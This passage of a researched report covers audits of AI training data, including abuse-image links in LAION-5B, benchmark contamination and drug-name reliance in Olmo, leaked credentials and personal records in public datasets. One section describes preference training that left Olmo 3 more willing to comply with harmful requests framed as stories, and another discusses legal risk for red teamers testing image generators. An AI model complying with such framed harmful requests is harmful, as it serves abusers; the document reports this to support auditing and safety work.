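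LAION still seems to be right that Stanford should have given it more notice. It took the dataset down on the day it learned of the study, so an earlier warning would probably have stopped new downloads some weeks sooner. Stanford could have given that warning without sharing any illegal links, and could have told the child protection bodies at the same time. Even with more notice, though, LAION would not have had a clean dataset by December, because the cleaning took eight months.

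### Removing the links without publishing a list of them

Thiel began the project hoping to find the illegal links and have LAION delete them. But he realized that because the dataset was stored in a system that records every change, deleting a few thousand links would create a public log of exactly those links. Even without a log, anyone with an old copy could compare it with the new one and get a list of links to abuse images. By December 2023 he thought websites should stop offering the LAION datasets altogether, with perhaps some copies kept for research.

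LAION published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. In early 2023, LAION had computed fingerprints of the images in the original dataset so it could detect whether anyone had swapped the picture behind a link to sabotage models. It could therefore compare those fingerprints with lists of known abuse images without opening any links.

| Who supplied the list | Fingerprints supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
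|---|---|---|
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The matches add up to 2,861, but LAION removed only 2,236 links on this basis because some links matched more than one list. Thiel had relied on C3P to confirm his findings, which would put many of the same images on both lists.

LAION advised other dataset makers to get lists from organisations such as C3P and the IWF. Comparing a new dataset with these lists is clearly worthwhile, but in the table, the C3P and IWF lists account for at most 1,147 of the 2,236 links that LAION removed. At least 1,089, nearly half, came only from Thiel's much shorter list. One likely reason is that LAION's comparison could match only identical files, whereas PhotoDNA could recognise a resized copy.

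LAION described the figure of 2,236 links as a strict upper bound. It had not opened the links, so it could not know how many were still active, and some might not be because child protection bodies work to have known images removed. Thiel had found 1,008 validated links that were live in December 2023, so LAION thought the other 1,228 probably no longer worked.

This is an upper bound only on the links to images on those lists that might still have worked in July 2024. The lists could not identify abuse images that nobody had reported, or altered copies of known images unless those copies were on Thiel's list. LAION therefore went too far when it wrote that its count "clearly refutes" claims of many thousands of links. Dead links also matter when asking what a model learned from, because a picture that disappeared from the web in 2023 may well have been there in 2022, when developers downloaded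 the images to train Stable Diffusion.

LAION removed far more than the matches so that the removals would not serve as a guide to the illegal images. In the main research version, it also removed entries that its classifier had rated very likely unsafe and that contained suspicious keywords, bringing the total to about 65 million. Only about one removed entry in 29,000 was a match, and many of those links no longer worked. People with old copies can compare them with the new index and delete whatever is missing from it, again without learning which entries were illegal. A second version leaves out about 176 million entries in total, including most sexual images. Hugging Face gives access to either version only to people who state their affiliation and agree to use the data for research.

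LAION also removed 399 links to pictures that Human Rights Watch had reported as exposing children's private information, though LAION could confirm this for only some of them. Human Rights Watch (2024) had found ordinary personal photographs of Australian and Brazilian children in the dataset. No list of known abuse images would have included these photographs, but Human Rights Watch found them because it was looking for a different kind of harm.

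### Stable Diffusion 1.5 remained available

Taking down the dataset had no effect on models already trained on it. Thiel was most worried about Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight image generator that Runway had released in 2022. Its makers had trained it on a broad selection of LAION-5B that included sexual images and pictures of children. Stability AI, which had paid for the computing, told 404 Media that Runway had released this version and that Stability AI's own models used a filtered part of the dataset.

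People were misusing such models well before anyone had counted the abuse images in the data. *Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, 2023), a June report from Stanford and Thorn, described offenders using open image generators to make CSAM. In October 2023 the IWF studied more than 11,000 AI-generated images that users of one dark-web forum had posted in a month, and judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal. Thiel knew of at least five recent cases in which people had apparently used models derived from Stable Diffusion to make sexual pictures of schoolchildren.

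He asked websites to stop distributing versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safeguards, and told Hendrix that "the majority of the harm is really in the models". Websites had moved quickly to restrict the data, but at the end of December he knew of none that had removed a model.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), users downloaded it more than six million times in one month that summer, more than any other image generator on the site. Runway removed it on 29 August 2024, the day before LAION released the cleaned dataset. A few days earlier, David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked the company why it was still there. Newsday reported that Runway described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of research models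 that it no longer maintained.

By then the model was also on Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, along with hundreds of versions that users had adapted. Civitai said it would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. It had little reason under American law to do more. Gupta argued that a model's weights probably do not count as a "visual depiction" under the federal definition, even if the model has memorised abuse images and can reproduce them.

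Thiel welcomed Re-LAION-5B, but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models". LAION had withdrawn the data within a day, while Runway took more than eight months to remove a model that offenders could use directly. Even if Runway had removed it promptly, copies would have remained on people's own computers, where nobody can update a filter or block a request.

### Did publishing the data help?

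Thiel told Hendrix that the analysis was possible only because the makers of Stable Diffusion had been open about their training material. He suspected that closed models had the same problem to varying degrees, and wanted outsiders to be able to audit their data too. The case is strong evidence that an auditor with the data can find problems that would not be visible in a model's outputs.

The case is weaker evidence that outsiders think of harms that developers overlook, because LAION had thought of this one in 2021 and tried to filter it out. Outsiders contributed a better method, the right partners and the persistence to continue after the first test found nothing. A child protection body could have done the same work privately before release if LAION had asked. Publication let outsiders audit the dataset without LAION's consent, which matters when a developer does not ask for an audit.

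Like the study of hateful captions, the count came too late for Stable Diffusion. Stanford published it 21 months after LAION announced the dataset.

Offenders needed the weights of an image generator and had little use for an index of billions of mostly ordinary pictures, so the open dataset was not mainly to blame for the misuse. If Stability AI and Runway had trained the same model on secret data and released the weights, people could have misused it in the same way, and Thiel could not have discovered the abuse images in its training data. The dataset also created a danger, because everyone who downloaded all the pictures also downloaded illegal ones, usually without knowing. Checking the pictures against known abuse images before publication would have reduced that danger with little loss of openness.

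LAION also faced a scandal after letting outsiders examine its dataset, while companies that kept their datasets private faced no comparable count of abuse images. Thiel noticed that later versions of Stable Diffusion had better safety measures but came with less information about their training data. A developer might disclose less after seeing what happened to LAION.

### NudeNet: six years on a download site

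NudeNet, a smaller dataset, went unchecked for much longer. It contains more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornographic websites, and researchers use it to build programs that detect nudity. From June 2019, anyone could download it from Academic Torrents, a site for sharing research data.

In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) announced that the collection contained child abuse images, according to Unpublished's *Dataset used to train AI models contains child sex abuse images* (2025). Through image matching and manual review, C3P found nearly 680 pictures that it knew or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful images of minors, as reported in its *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*. More than 120 showed victims it could identify. C3P did not search for abuse images it had never seen before, so this count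 is also a minimum.

That is about one picture in 1,000, thousands of times the rate of validated links in LAION-5B, although the two counts use different definitions. A random sample of 3,000 images would have contained about three, so rarity cannot explain why the problem stayed hidden for six years, as it partly can for LAION-5B. The researchers who used NudeNet expected to see naked people, often could not have judged their ages, and had no lawful way to investigate a suspicion. They also held the pictures themselves, not just links.

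C3P found more than 250 academic works that had cited or used the dataset, or had used a classifier trained on it. It looked at 50 of these and found that 13 had used the images and 29 the classifier. C3P sent Academic Torrents a removal notice, and the site no longer offers the images C3P identified, but researchers may still have their own copies. C3P recommended that distributors check datasets before sharing them and give users a way to report illegal content, and that university ethics boards ask where the data for a project comes from.

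### Legal permission to test

The same laws restrict people who test models. A red teamer who asks an image generator for abuse images to test its safeguards may commit a crime if the safeguards fail. In November 2025 a British minister told the House of Lords that testers could face prosecution for this (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). Hanson (2025), writing for the government, argued that developers therefore could not tell when their safeguards failed or whether a fix had worked.

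Britain responded with the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received royal assent on 29 April 2026. It lets a government minister make regulations that give authorised testers a defence against prosecution, under strict conditions. The defence can also cover tests for extreme pornography and for intimate images made or shared without consent. The government's 2026 factsheet on the Act gives the example of an organisation that needs to possess an abuse-image generator to learn what it can do.

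The Act does not itself authorise any tester, and most of it takes effect only on dates that ministers choose. Ministers explained the defence mainly in terms of testing models. The regulations they write will determine whether it helps someone who wants to search a dataset, as Thiel did. The government decides who qualifies, so the permission covers only the auditors it selects, not everyone who suspects a problem.

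The Act also makes it a crime to possess or supply an image generator optimised to produce CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. The factsheet says the offence will not criminalise AI developers whose models other people misuse, so it would presumably not cover a general-purpose model such as Stable Diffusion 1.5. Offenders already have many such optimised generators. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* counted 491 reports containing realistic AI-generated abuse images in 2025, up from 193 the year before.

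Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, proposed in 2025 that the US Congress let companies test their models for such outputs without fear of prosecution, according to Tech Policy Press. Pfefferkorn was still asking Congress to act in early 2026, in an article summarised by Newser. The article compared the delay with the treatment of computer security researchers, whom the Justice Department promised to protect only after major Russian hacks.

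## Olmo, 2024 to 2026: language models released with all their training data

LAION published datasets that other organisations used to train models. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit whose staff had helped audit WebText in 2020, publishes both its Olmo language models and the text they were trained on, so an auditor who notices a fault in a model's answers can look for its source in the data. Several outside teams have tried this, and their results help show what auditors can learn from the data that they could not learn from the weights alone.

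### What Ai2 publishes

When Ai2 released its first model in February 2024, many developers were publishing their models' weights, but few published their training data. *OLMo* (2024), the paper about that model, argued that this made it hard to study how training data affects what a model can and can't do. Ai2 therefore released Dolma, a dataset of 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). *Dolma* (2024) lists its contents as web pages, scientific papers, code, public-domain books, social media and encyclopedias, all in English. Ai2 also released the software it had used to filter the text and remove duplicates.

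| Release | Weights | Main training data |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, February 2024 | Up to 7 billion | Dolma, 3 trillion tokens |
| OLMo 2, November 2024 to March 2025 | 7, 13 and 32 billion | A new mixture, with selected data added late in training |
| Olmo 3, November 2025 | 7 and 32 billion | Dolma 3 Mix, 5.9 trillion tokens |
| Olmicro, November 2026 | Five sizes, 275 million to 2.7 billion | 423 billion to 5.07 trillion tokens, depending on size |

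Ai2 published thousands of checkpoints with *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). These copies of the model's weights, saved during training, let researchers see when a behaviour first appeared. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes training on 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens with more mathematics, code and question answering, and then on 50 or 100 billion tokens that included long documents. Ai2 also published Dolci, the data then used to teach the model to follow instructions. It includes pairs of answers, with one marked as preferred and the other as rejected.

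An auditor has to check which version of the data a particular model was trained on. For example, the European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* page links Olmo 3.1, the December 2025 update, to a main dataset with "5.5T" in its name, not 5.9T.

Outsiders can search Olmo's training text to find how often a drug's name appears or whether the text includes a test question, which they cannot do with an open-weight model such as Llama 3.1. However, publishing text on this scale can attract copyright claims.

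### Two earlier audits of text datasets

Ai2 researchers had examined other developers' data before publishing their own. In 2021 Dodge and colleagues audited C4, a dataset Google had made from Common Crawl's archive of the web. Google had dropped every page that contained a word on a list of obscene and sexual terms. They found that this filter disproportionately removed text by and about minorities, including pages that mentioned gay and lesbian people. It removed 42% of documents in African American English and about 6% of those in white American English. The auditors could not have found this from C4 alone, which lacked the removed pages, so they recreated the dataset without the filter and compared the two.

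*What's In My Big Data?*, published by Elazar and colleagues in 2023, applied the same counting and search tools to ten datasets. It found personal data, leaked test questions and many duplicates. Duplicates made up about half of the documents in one large dataset, RedPajama. Ai2 released these tools too.

### How to search trillions of tokens

A person reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need more than 30,000 years to finish Olmo 3's main dataset. A computer would also be slow if it had to scan all the text for every question. Infini-gram, Ai2's search engine, avoids that scan. It can count how often a phrase of any length appears in a huge dataset and show where, as Ai2 (2026) explains in a newsletter.

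The index behind infini-gram is a suffix array. This is a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there. Suppose the whole dataset were "the cat saw the dog and the cat ran". Its index would look like this:

| Place in the list | Position in the text | Text from that position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | and the cat ran |
| 2 | 8 | cat ran |
| 3 | 2 | cat saw the dog... |
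| 4 | 5 | dog and the cat ran |
| 5 | 9 | ran |
| 6 | 3 | saw the dog and... |
| 7 | 7 | the cat ran |
| 8 | 1 | the cat saw the... |
| 9 | 4 | the dog and the... |

To find "the cat", the program checks the middle entry in the list, "ran". The phrase comes later in the alphabet, so the program skips the first half and checks the middle of what remains, and so on. Entries that start with "the cat" are next to each other, so the program only has to find the first and last. These are at places 7 and 8 in the list, so the phrase occurs twice, at positions 7 and 1 in the text.

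Each step halves the part of the list left to search. With 5.9 trillion entries, the program needs about 43 steps to find one end of the block and fewer than 100 to find both. But the index needs a lot of storage because it has an entry for every token. At six bytes each, a single list for this dataset would take about 35 terabytes.

OlmoTrace, a feature of Ai2's public demonstration, uses infini-gram to link passages of an answer to training text. If the model answers "Yesterday the cat ran home", OlmoTrace starts from each word and looks for the longest phrase that appears in the data. Starting from "the", it finds "the cat ran", because "the cat ran home" doesn't appear. It drops the match "cat ran" because that is part of the longer one. It then highlights "the cat ran" and links it to position 7 in the data. In a real answer, most short matches are everyday phrases, so OlmoTrace keeps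 the longest and most unusual matches.

### Why a match does not show what caused an answer

An exact match proves only that the words were in the training data. The model might have produced the same words without that document, especially if the phrase is common. It might also have learned a claim from documents that word it differently, which an exact search cannot find.

A match also does not show that an answer is true, because a false sentence can consist entirely of phrases that appear in true ones. When Willison asked Olmo 3 to write his conference biography, the model's reasoning included the false claim that he had co-founded the AI company Cohere. OlmoTrace still listed training documents that shared phrases with the response.

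To show that a text caused a behaviour, researchers have to change the data, retrain the model and compare the results. They can do this with Olmo because Ai2 publishes the code and checkpoints as well as the data. Ai2's *Studying how models learn* (2025) describes one such experiment, in which a team including researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, inserted new facts during training and observed how the model learned them.

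### Ai2's case for full openness

In July 2026, Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* argued that people should not have to rely on a developer's assurances about a model. Open weights let people use and adapt a model, but they also need the data, code and checkpoints to reproduce results or test safety claims. Ai2 cited research on clinical bias, paraphrased test questions and drug names, and wrote that "a fully open model was essential" in every case, but this is true of only some of the results.

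### Patients' gender: a result that needed only the weights

*Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) studied how language models represent patients. Earlier research had found that GPT-4 exaggerates links between diseases and groups of people. When asked for a description of a patient with rheumatoid arthritis, it described a woman 97% of the time, although only about 66% of real patients are women.

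The team had the first Olmo model write 1,000 short case descriptions for each of several diseases. In these descriptions, 94% of multiple sclerosis patients were women, compared with about 76% in reality. For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, 98% were women, compared with about 64% in reality.

The researchers then looked for where the model represented gender. They ran the sentence "The patient is Male" through the model and recorded the internal values it computed for "Male" at each layer. While the model was processing a request for a case description, they replaced its values at the end of the disease's name with the recorded ones. When they did this at layer 18 and at least doubled the recorded values, every patient the model described was a man. In one example, the patient's name and gender changed but the main diagnoses stayed the same. Race was harder to change and usually required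 replacing values in several neighbouring layers at once.

The same replacements also affected predictions, such as whether a patient was at risk of depression. A doctor reading the prediction would not see that gender had influenced it.

None of this requires the training data. Ahsan and colleagues repeated the gender experiment on two open-weight models. The share of men among multiple sclerosis patients rose from 7% to 100% in Llama 3.1 and from 2% to 85% in Gemma 2. According to Ai2's *Clinical NLP using Olmo* (2025), Byron Wallace, one of the researchers, said they needed an open model for access to "weights and activations" (activations are the model's internal values). The training data would help researchers find out whether the model exaggerates because its training text does. They could count how often that text describes patients with multiple sclerosis as women.

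Ai2 mentioned this research alongside a Johns Hopkins University study that depends more on the training data. Developers often state a cutoff date for a model's knowledge. In that study, *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) found that a model's knowledge of a subject often ends at a different date. Outsiders can discover the mismatch by questioning the model, but the cause is in the training data, because even a recent copy of the web contains many outdated pages (Ai2, 2025).

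### Paraphrased test questions: a search that needed the data

Developers measure a model's abilities with standard tests, and the scores can influence decisions about releasing it. If the test questions are in the training data, the scores will be too high, so developers search their data for copies of the questions. But a search for identical wording misses paraphrases.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for paraphrases in Olmo 3's data. They counted a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test question. Their search had two steps:

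1. A program converted each test question and each piece of training text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and picked out the texts most similar to each question. The team processed all of the later training data but only 1% of the general text, about 260 gigabytes in total.
2. A language model judged whether the similar texts were really duplicates, and a stronger model rechecked the ones it had flagged.

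They found at least one duplicate for every question in MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises, and for 76% of the questions in CodeForces, a set of harder programming problems. The filter Ai2 used on Olmo 3 would have removed only 5.8% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.1% of the MBPP ones. No other developer's published filter removed more than 6.5%.

The team calls its estimates lower bounds because it searched only part of the data and the judge missed some duplicates, but false matches may have made the estimates too high. In a check against human labels, the first judge wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of pairs that were not duplicates, and the team examined up to 500 candidates per question. At that error rate, almost every question would get a false match, so the 76% depends on how many false matches the second model removed. The result for MBPP is easier to believe, because exercises such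 as flattening a nested list are common in any large collection of code.

To measure the effect on scores, the researchers trained Olmo 3's 7-billion-weight model on copies or paraphrases of half the questions in a test and then gave it both halves. The effect varied by test:

| Test | Score before | After paraphrases: trained half | After paraphrases: other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 66.0% | 85.8% | 86.2% |
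| MBPP (Python exercises) | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% |

The MuSR and ZebraLogic rows each show results for one of several kinds of paraphrase. All the kinds gave similar results for MuSR, but the score fell to about 28% on the most heavily altered ZebraLogic puzzles.

On MuSR, the model improved just as much on questions whose paraphrases it had not seen. It did not improve on a related test of detective puzzles, so it may have learned the style of MuSR rather than a general skill. This is weak evidence because the model scored 28% on the detective puzzles, close to the 24% it would get by guessing. After training on the MBPP paraphrases, the model also improved on a second programming test, from 55% to 67%, which looks more like real learning.

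The researchers also tried to reproduce a realistic amount of duplication. For a given MBPP question, about 40% of the most similar 0.1% of texts were duplicates, or 4 in every 10,000 texts overall. After training on a mix that included paraphrases of each MuSR question at that rate, Olmo 3 scored 11.4 points higher on the other half of the test than a model trained without them. Part of this gap arose because the comparison model got worse during training. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models gained 9.9 and 11.4 points.

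The rate is realistic for MBPP but probably not for MuSR, since the team found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the data it searched. The team also added paraphrases of 125 questions at once, so the paraphrases made up 5% of the mix. The experiment shows that paraphrases can inflate a score, but it doesn't measure how much they inflate any model's published scores.

Only the search needed Olmo's data. The training experiment used Qwen models, whose original data is secret. But without the search, nobody would know whether such duplicates occur in practice or how badly the usual filters miss them.

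Spiesberger and colleagues warned readers not to conclude that Olmo is unusually contaminated, since that would discourage other developers from publishing their data.

### Drug names: a small part of the study needed the data

Many drug names end in an affix, a syllable or two that indicates the type of drug. Names ending in "-cillin", for instance, belong to antibiotics related to penicillin. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models have learned facts about particular drugs or just infer them from these affixes.

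They took 653 real drugs and made three altered versions of each name. For ampicillin, one version kept the real affix but had an invented beginning ("dimicillin"), one kept the real beginning but had an invented ending, and one was entirely invented ("dimiglimto"). They then measured the probability that the model would pick the correct description of the drug from four options. The affix score is the share of the model's response to the real name that the affix alone produces:

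Affix score = (probability with only the real affix − probability with an invented name) ÷ (probability with the real name − probability with an invented name)

Suppose the model picks the right description with probability 0.9 for ampicillin, 0.7 for dimicillin and 0.2 for dimiglimto. The affix score is (0.7 − 0.2) ÷ (0.9 − 0.2), or about 0.71, so most of what looks like knowledge of ampicillin comes from "-cillin". Similar formulas score the beginning of the name and the whole name, and the three scores add up to 1.

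In a second test, the model had to answer yes or no to a user's question about whether a drug treats a condition. The results for Olmo 3's 7-billion-weight model were:

| What the model's response depended on | Choosing a description | Questions about treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The whole name | 115 drugs (18%) | 172 (26%) |
| Mainly the affix | 120 (18%) | 80 (12%) |
| No reliable difference from an invented name | 384 (59%) | 334 (51%) |
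| The beginning of the name, or a mixture | 34 (5%) | 67 (10%) |

Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) took the third row to mean that the model showed no real sign of knowing those drugs. That is a fair reading of the first test, where the model chose the right description for only about a fifth of them, no better than guessing. It is less certain for the second test, because a model that answers yes to every name will show no difference between real and invented drugs, even if it knows the real ones. Meditron, a medical model in the same study, behaved much like this.

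Guessing from the affix is often sensible but can cause errors. Olmo 3, for example, described antazoline with facts about naphazoline, a different drug. When the researchers asked it to explain its choices for 70 drugs where it had relied on the affix, it mentioned the affix in only three cases. In 53 others, it described the drug correctly without mentioning the affix. A doctor reading those explanations would probably assume that the model knew the drug.

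To learn where the habit came from, Mo and colleagues used infini-gram to count how often each drug's name appeared in the training data. In the first test, the model relied more on the affix for rarer drugs, with a correlation of −0.21 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). In the second test, a name's frequency did not correlate significantly with the affix score (−0.06). Only the first test therefore supports Ai2's summary that rarer drugs lead to more reliance on the affix, and the support is weak. The correlation also does not show that rarity caused the behaviour, since rare drugs may differ from common ones in other ways.

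Only this comparison with word counts needed the training data. The researchers also scored drug names with two open-weight models and tested invented drugs on ten models, including Gemini and GPT-5-mini, which they could only query.

### Tracing a weakened safeguard to its training examples

The strongest example of an audit that needed the training data came after Ai2's July article. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, examined the stage of Olmo 3's training that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. According to Ai2 (2026), this stage made the model more capable overall but also more willing to comply with harmful requests, for instance when a user framed them as part of a story.

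Goodfire traced part of the change to training pairs in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one didn't. It then altered the training and tested whether the model could keep its new abilities without becoming less safe. An auditor with only the finished weights could have measured the problem but not found the examples that contributed to it.

The same analysis found that the model had become more willing to write fan fiction in which characters sitting in a pond pass gas and kill the fish, a change nobody had thought to test for. This change is trivial in itself, but it supports the idea behind free-form audits, because Goodfire's method started from the data and did not need a list of harms. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that the method can predict such changes before a developer trains the model, when they are easiest to prevent.

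Evidence conflicts on whether deleting the suspect examples works. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, an earlier experiment on OLMo 2, Goodfire removed examples it had linked to one harmful behaviour and retrained the model, which then showed much less of it. But *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, reports worse results for broader behaviours. The researchers used several methods to pick out the Olmo training examples that seemed most responsible for a behaviour, but removing them and retraining often worked less well than removing examples at random.

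A narrow behaviour may come from a few identifiable training examples, while a broad one may come from thousands that each contribute a little. If so, access to the data will help developers repair narrow faults much more than broad ones.

### Whether findings about Olmo apply to stronger models

Olmo is far behind the strongest models of late 2026. Its largest version is a year old and has 32 billion weights, fewer than a fifth as many as GPT-3 had in 2020. In Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, its developers called it the best fully open model at its release but conceded that "these aren't huge models". The gap is hard to quantify because Ai2 mostly compares its models with others of similar size. For example, Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* reports that the largest Olmicro model scored 56.5 on a set of standard tests, about the same as SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights.

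Some of the faults that researchers studied in Olmo also occur in larger models. GPT-4 also exaggerated the share of women among patients. In the drug study, larger models were more likely than smaller ones to match an invented name to a drug class when choosing a description. More capable models can apply the pattern more consistently, so they will not necessarily stop making this mistake.

The numbers are much less likely to hold for other models. A larger model trained on more text probably had more about rare drugs in its training data, so the share it fails to recognise may be far below half. The share of test questions with paraphrases in Olmo's data is weak evidence of the share in OpenAI's or Google's data. Auditors can still use Olmo to learn what to look for, then test for it by querying a closed model.

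A bigger gap is that Olmo lacks abilities that only the most advanced models have. If it cannot carry out a complex cyberattack, for example, nobody can use it to find out which training data teaches a model to do so.

### Who can afford such audits, and what they have fixed

The computing power needed varies widely with the question. Looking up a phrase in infini-gram takes almost none, because Ai2 has already built the index. Ahsan and colleagues ran their models on a single Nvidia A100, a processor that many universities have. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight of the faster H100 processors just to convert their 260 gigabytes of text. Converting all of Olmo 3's data could take up to 100 times as long, or roughly 200 days on the same machines, and Spiesberger and colleagues wrote that they did not have the resources to do it.

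Retraining is even more expensive, though Olmicro should make it easier. Ai2 trained the smallest version in about a day on one machine with eight processors, so a university could train it several times with different data. The largest took a week on 16 such machines. Building the original models also takes money that few public institutions have. The US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia awarded Ai2 $152 million for open AI infrastructure, according to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026).

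At least one audit led Ai2 to correct its data. While looking for paraphrases, Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test in the data for a late stage of Olmo 3's training. Ai2 had been reporting the model's score on that test. The error would have been very hard to prove without the data. But it affected a test score and did not endanger anyone.

The other audits produced possible repairs. Ahsan and colleagues could change a patient's gender while the model was running. This is useful for studying bias but would not make the model's patients realistic, because it turned nearly all the women into men. Goodfire tested changes to the training, but neither Ai2's account of that work nor its article on drug names reports any resulting change to Ai2's own models.

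Removing something from a finished model is also difficult. Ai2 reports that researchers at Saarland University and the Canadian institute Mila studied the first Olmo model and found that the more often a fact appears in the training data, the harder it is to make the model forget it. Most of these audits came out months after the models did, so their results can mainly improve later releases, as with the audits of LAION's datasets.

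## Passwords and personal records in public datasets, and audits that keep data private

Researchers have searched Olmo's training data for test questions and drug names. The same kind of search can find a working password or a photo of someone's passport, and a thief can run it as easily as an auditor. Two teams of auditors, one in 2025 and one in 2026, found a great deal of such material in public datasets. EleutherAI, the volunteer group that published the Pile, has tried a way to let outsiders search a dataset while keeping it private.

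### 221,303 working credentials

Programs log in to online services with credentials, such as passwords or the long strings of characters called keys and tokens. Programmers sometimes leave these in code they publish, and dataset makers then copy the code. Truffle Security, which sells software for finding leaked credentials, scanned every public dataset on Hugging Face for them. In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey (2026) reported that the scan covered 187 million files, or 7.6 petabytes (7.6 million gigabytes), and found 221,303 different credentials that still worked, in 6,003 datasets.

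The company's scanner, TruffleHog, first looks for text in the format of a known credential type. It then tries the credential on the service that issued it, and counts it as live only if the service accepts it. This excludes expired keys and the dummy keys that programmers put in examples. To judge what a live key could give access to, Ayrey's team looked only at metadata, such as the size of a database, and did not read records or download files.

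Thieves could have done serious damage with some of the credentials. 223 of them were tokens that gave full write access to code on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share software. A thief with such a token could add malicious code to a program that other people install. Another credential gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal data. Ayrey estimated that this data covered about 3.7% of the world's population (roughly 300 million people), but left the details to a later post.

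Many other credentials gave access to almost nothing. The team found 8,594 working database logins, but the median database of the most common type held only 2.8 megabytes, and many had names like "test" or "myfirstdatabase". Truffle Security gains customers when such figures alarm people, so it matters that Ayrey published the small median as well as the frightening examples. The total is believable because a service either accepts a key or doesn't, but it is a poor measure of how much harm the keys could do.

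The company told Hugging Face before publishing. Hugging Face's chief technology officer, Julien Chaumond, contributed code that lets TruffleHog scan another kind of storage, where the company then found many more keys. Hugging Face has announced a partnership that brings the scanner to its platform. Ayrey withheld the names of the people and organisations whose credentials had leaked, and asked the services that issue keys to help revoke them.

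### Most leaked keys go on working

Even after its owner has been warned, a leaked key stays dangerous until somebody cancels it. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* reports that 88% of 10,616 leaked keys to AWS, Amazon's cloud computing service, still worked when Truffle retested them in August 2026. All of them had worked when Truffle's scanners first found them. This gives only a rough idea of how many of the 221,303 credentials have stopped working, because the AWS keys came from public code and software packages as well as Hugging Face, and some had surfaced too recently for their owners to have had much time to cancel them.

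The company published that study alongside the launch of a product that analyses AWS keys. Its figures again suggest why so few owners cancel leaked keys. Median spending in July was three cents among the accounts whose bills it could read, so a typical key belongs to an experiment its owner has forgotten. Amazon had also noticed some of the leaks and restricted 929 of the 7,590 keys that belonged to individual users. Those keys can still be used to log in but allow less access, so the 88% figure somewhat overstates what a thief could use. Amazon had flagged 112 of the restricted keys at least three years earlier and told their owners, who had not cancelled them.

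In September, Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) reported on The Stack v3, a snapshot of 224 million public GitHub repositories (project folders) that its makers assembled for training language models. The title gives the number of credentials that still worked in July 2026, nearly a year after the makers finished collecting the code. The median one had been public for 784 days. "Nobody Revoked Them" is true by definition, since the company counted only credentials that still worked. It did not report how many others their owners had revoked by then, so the study gives no revocation rate.

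A service can cancel a key without waiting for its owner. According to TechRadar's *Private API keys and passwords found in AI training dataset*, an earlier scan by Truffle Security found nearly 12,000 working credentials in Common Crawl's web archive, and the company notified the services and helped them fix the problem. GitHub forwards leaked tokens to the services that issued them but, as Truffle Security points out, does not require those services to revoke them. Some services hesitate, presumably because automatic cancellation would break some customers' software without warning.

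### Passports and résumés in CommonPool

DataComp CommonPool, released in April 2023, is a successor to LAION-5B with 12.8 billion pairs of images and captions. Its makers built it much as LAION built its datasets and published only links and captions. They likewise allowed commercial use despite intending it for research. They supplied a program that downloads the images and warned that the dataset very likely contained sensitive information.

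In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) examined a random sample of 12.8 million image-caption pairs, 0.1% of the dataset. They used software to read any text in the images, searched that text and the captions for keywords, and ran Presidio, a Microsoft tool that flags names, addresses, identity numbers and similar details. They then checked the flagged images by eye, because Presidio often mistook random digits for account numbers.

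They found credit cards with the holder's name and security code, driving licences, passports and documents showing US social security numbers. They did not estimate how many identity documents the full dataset contains. The pictures of children included a passport, and a photograph of a child unconscious in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption. About 102,000 images in the subset carried location data from a camera or phone. Of the 5,000 they checked, 28.6% gave exact coordinates.

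The auditors measured résumés more carefully. Their keyword search returned 3,634 images they could download, of which 805 showed a readable résumé or cover letter that did not look fake. They then searched online for the people named. For 168 of the documents, they found a LinkedIn profile, news article or similar page that matched at least three details, such as a job title, city and university. The subset was a random thousandth of the dataset, so the full dataset would contain about 168,000 such documents, with a 95% confidence interval from 136,000 to 200,000. The number of real people's résumés is probably higher, since the search missed some and many people have no public profile.

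Most of the 168 gave contact details. Some also listed the applicant's religion, disability or criminal record, and a few exposed other people's details, such as a referee's phone number or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

### Why blurring the faces was not enough

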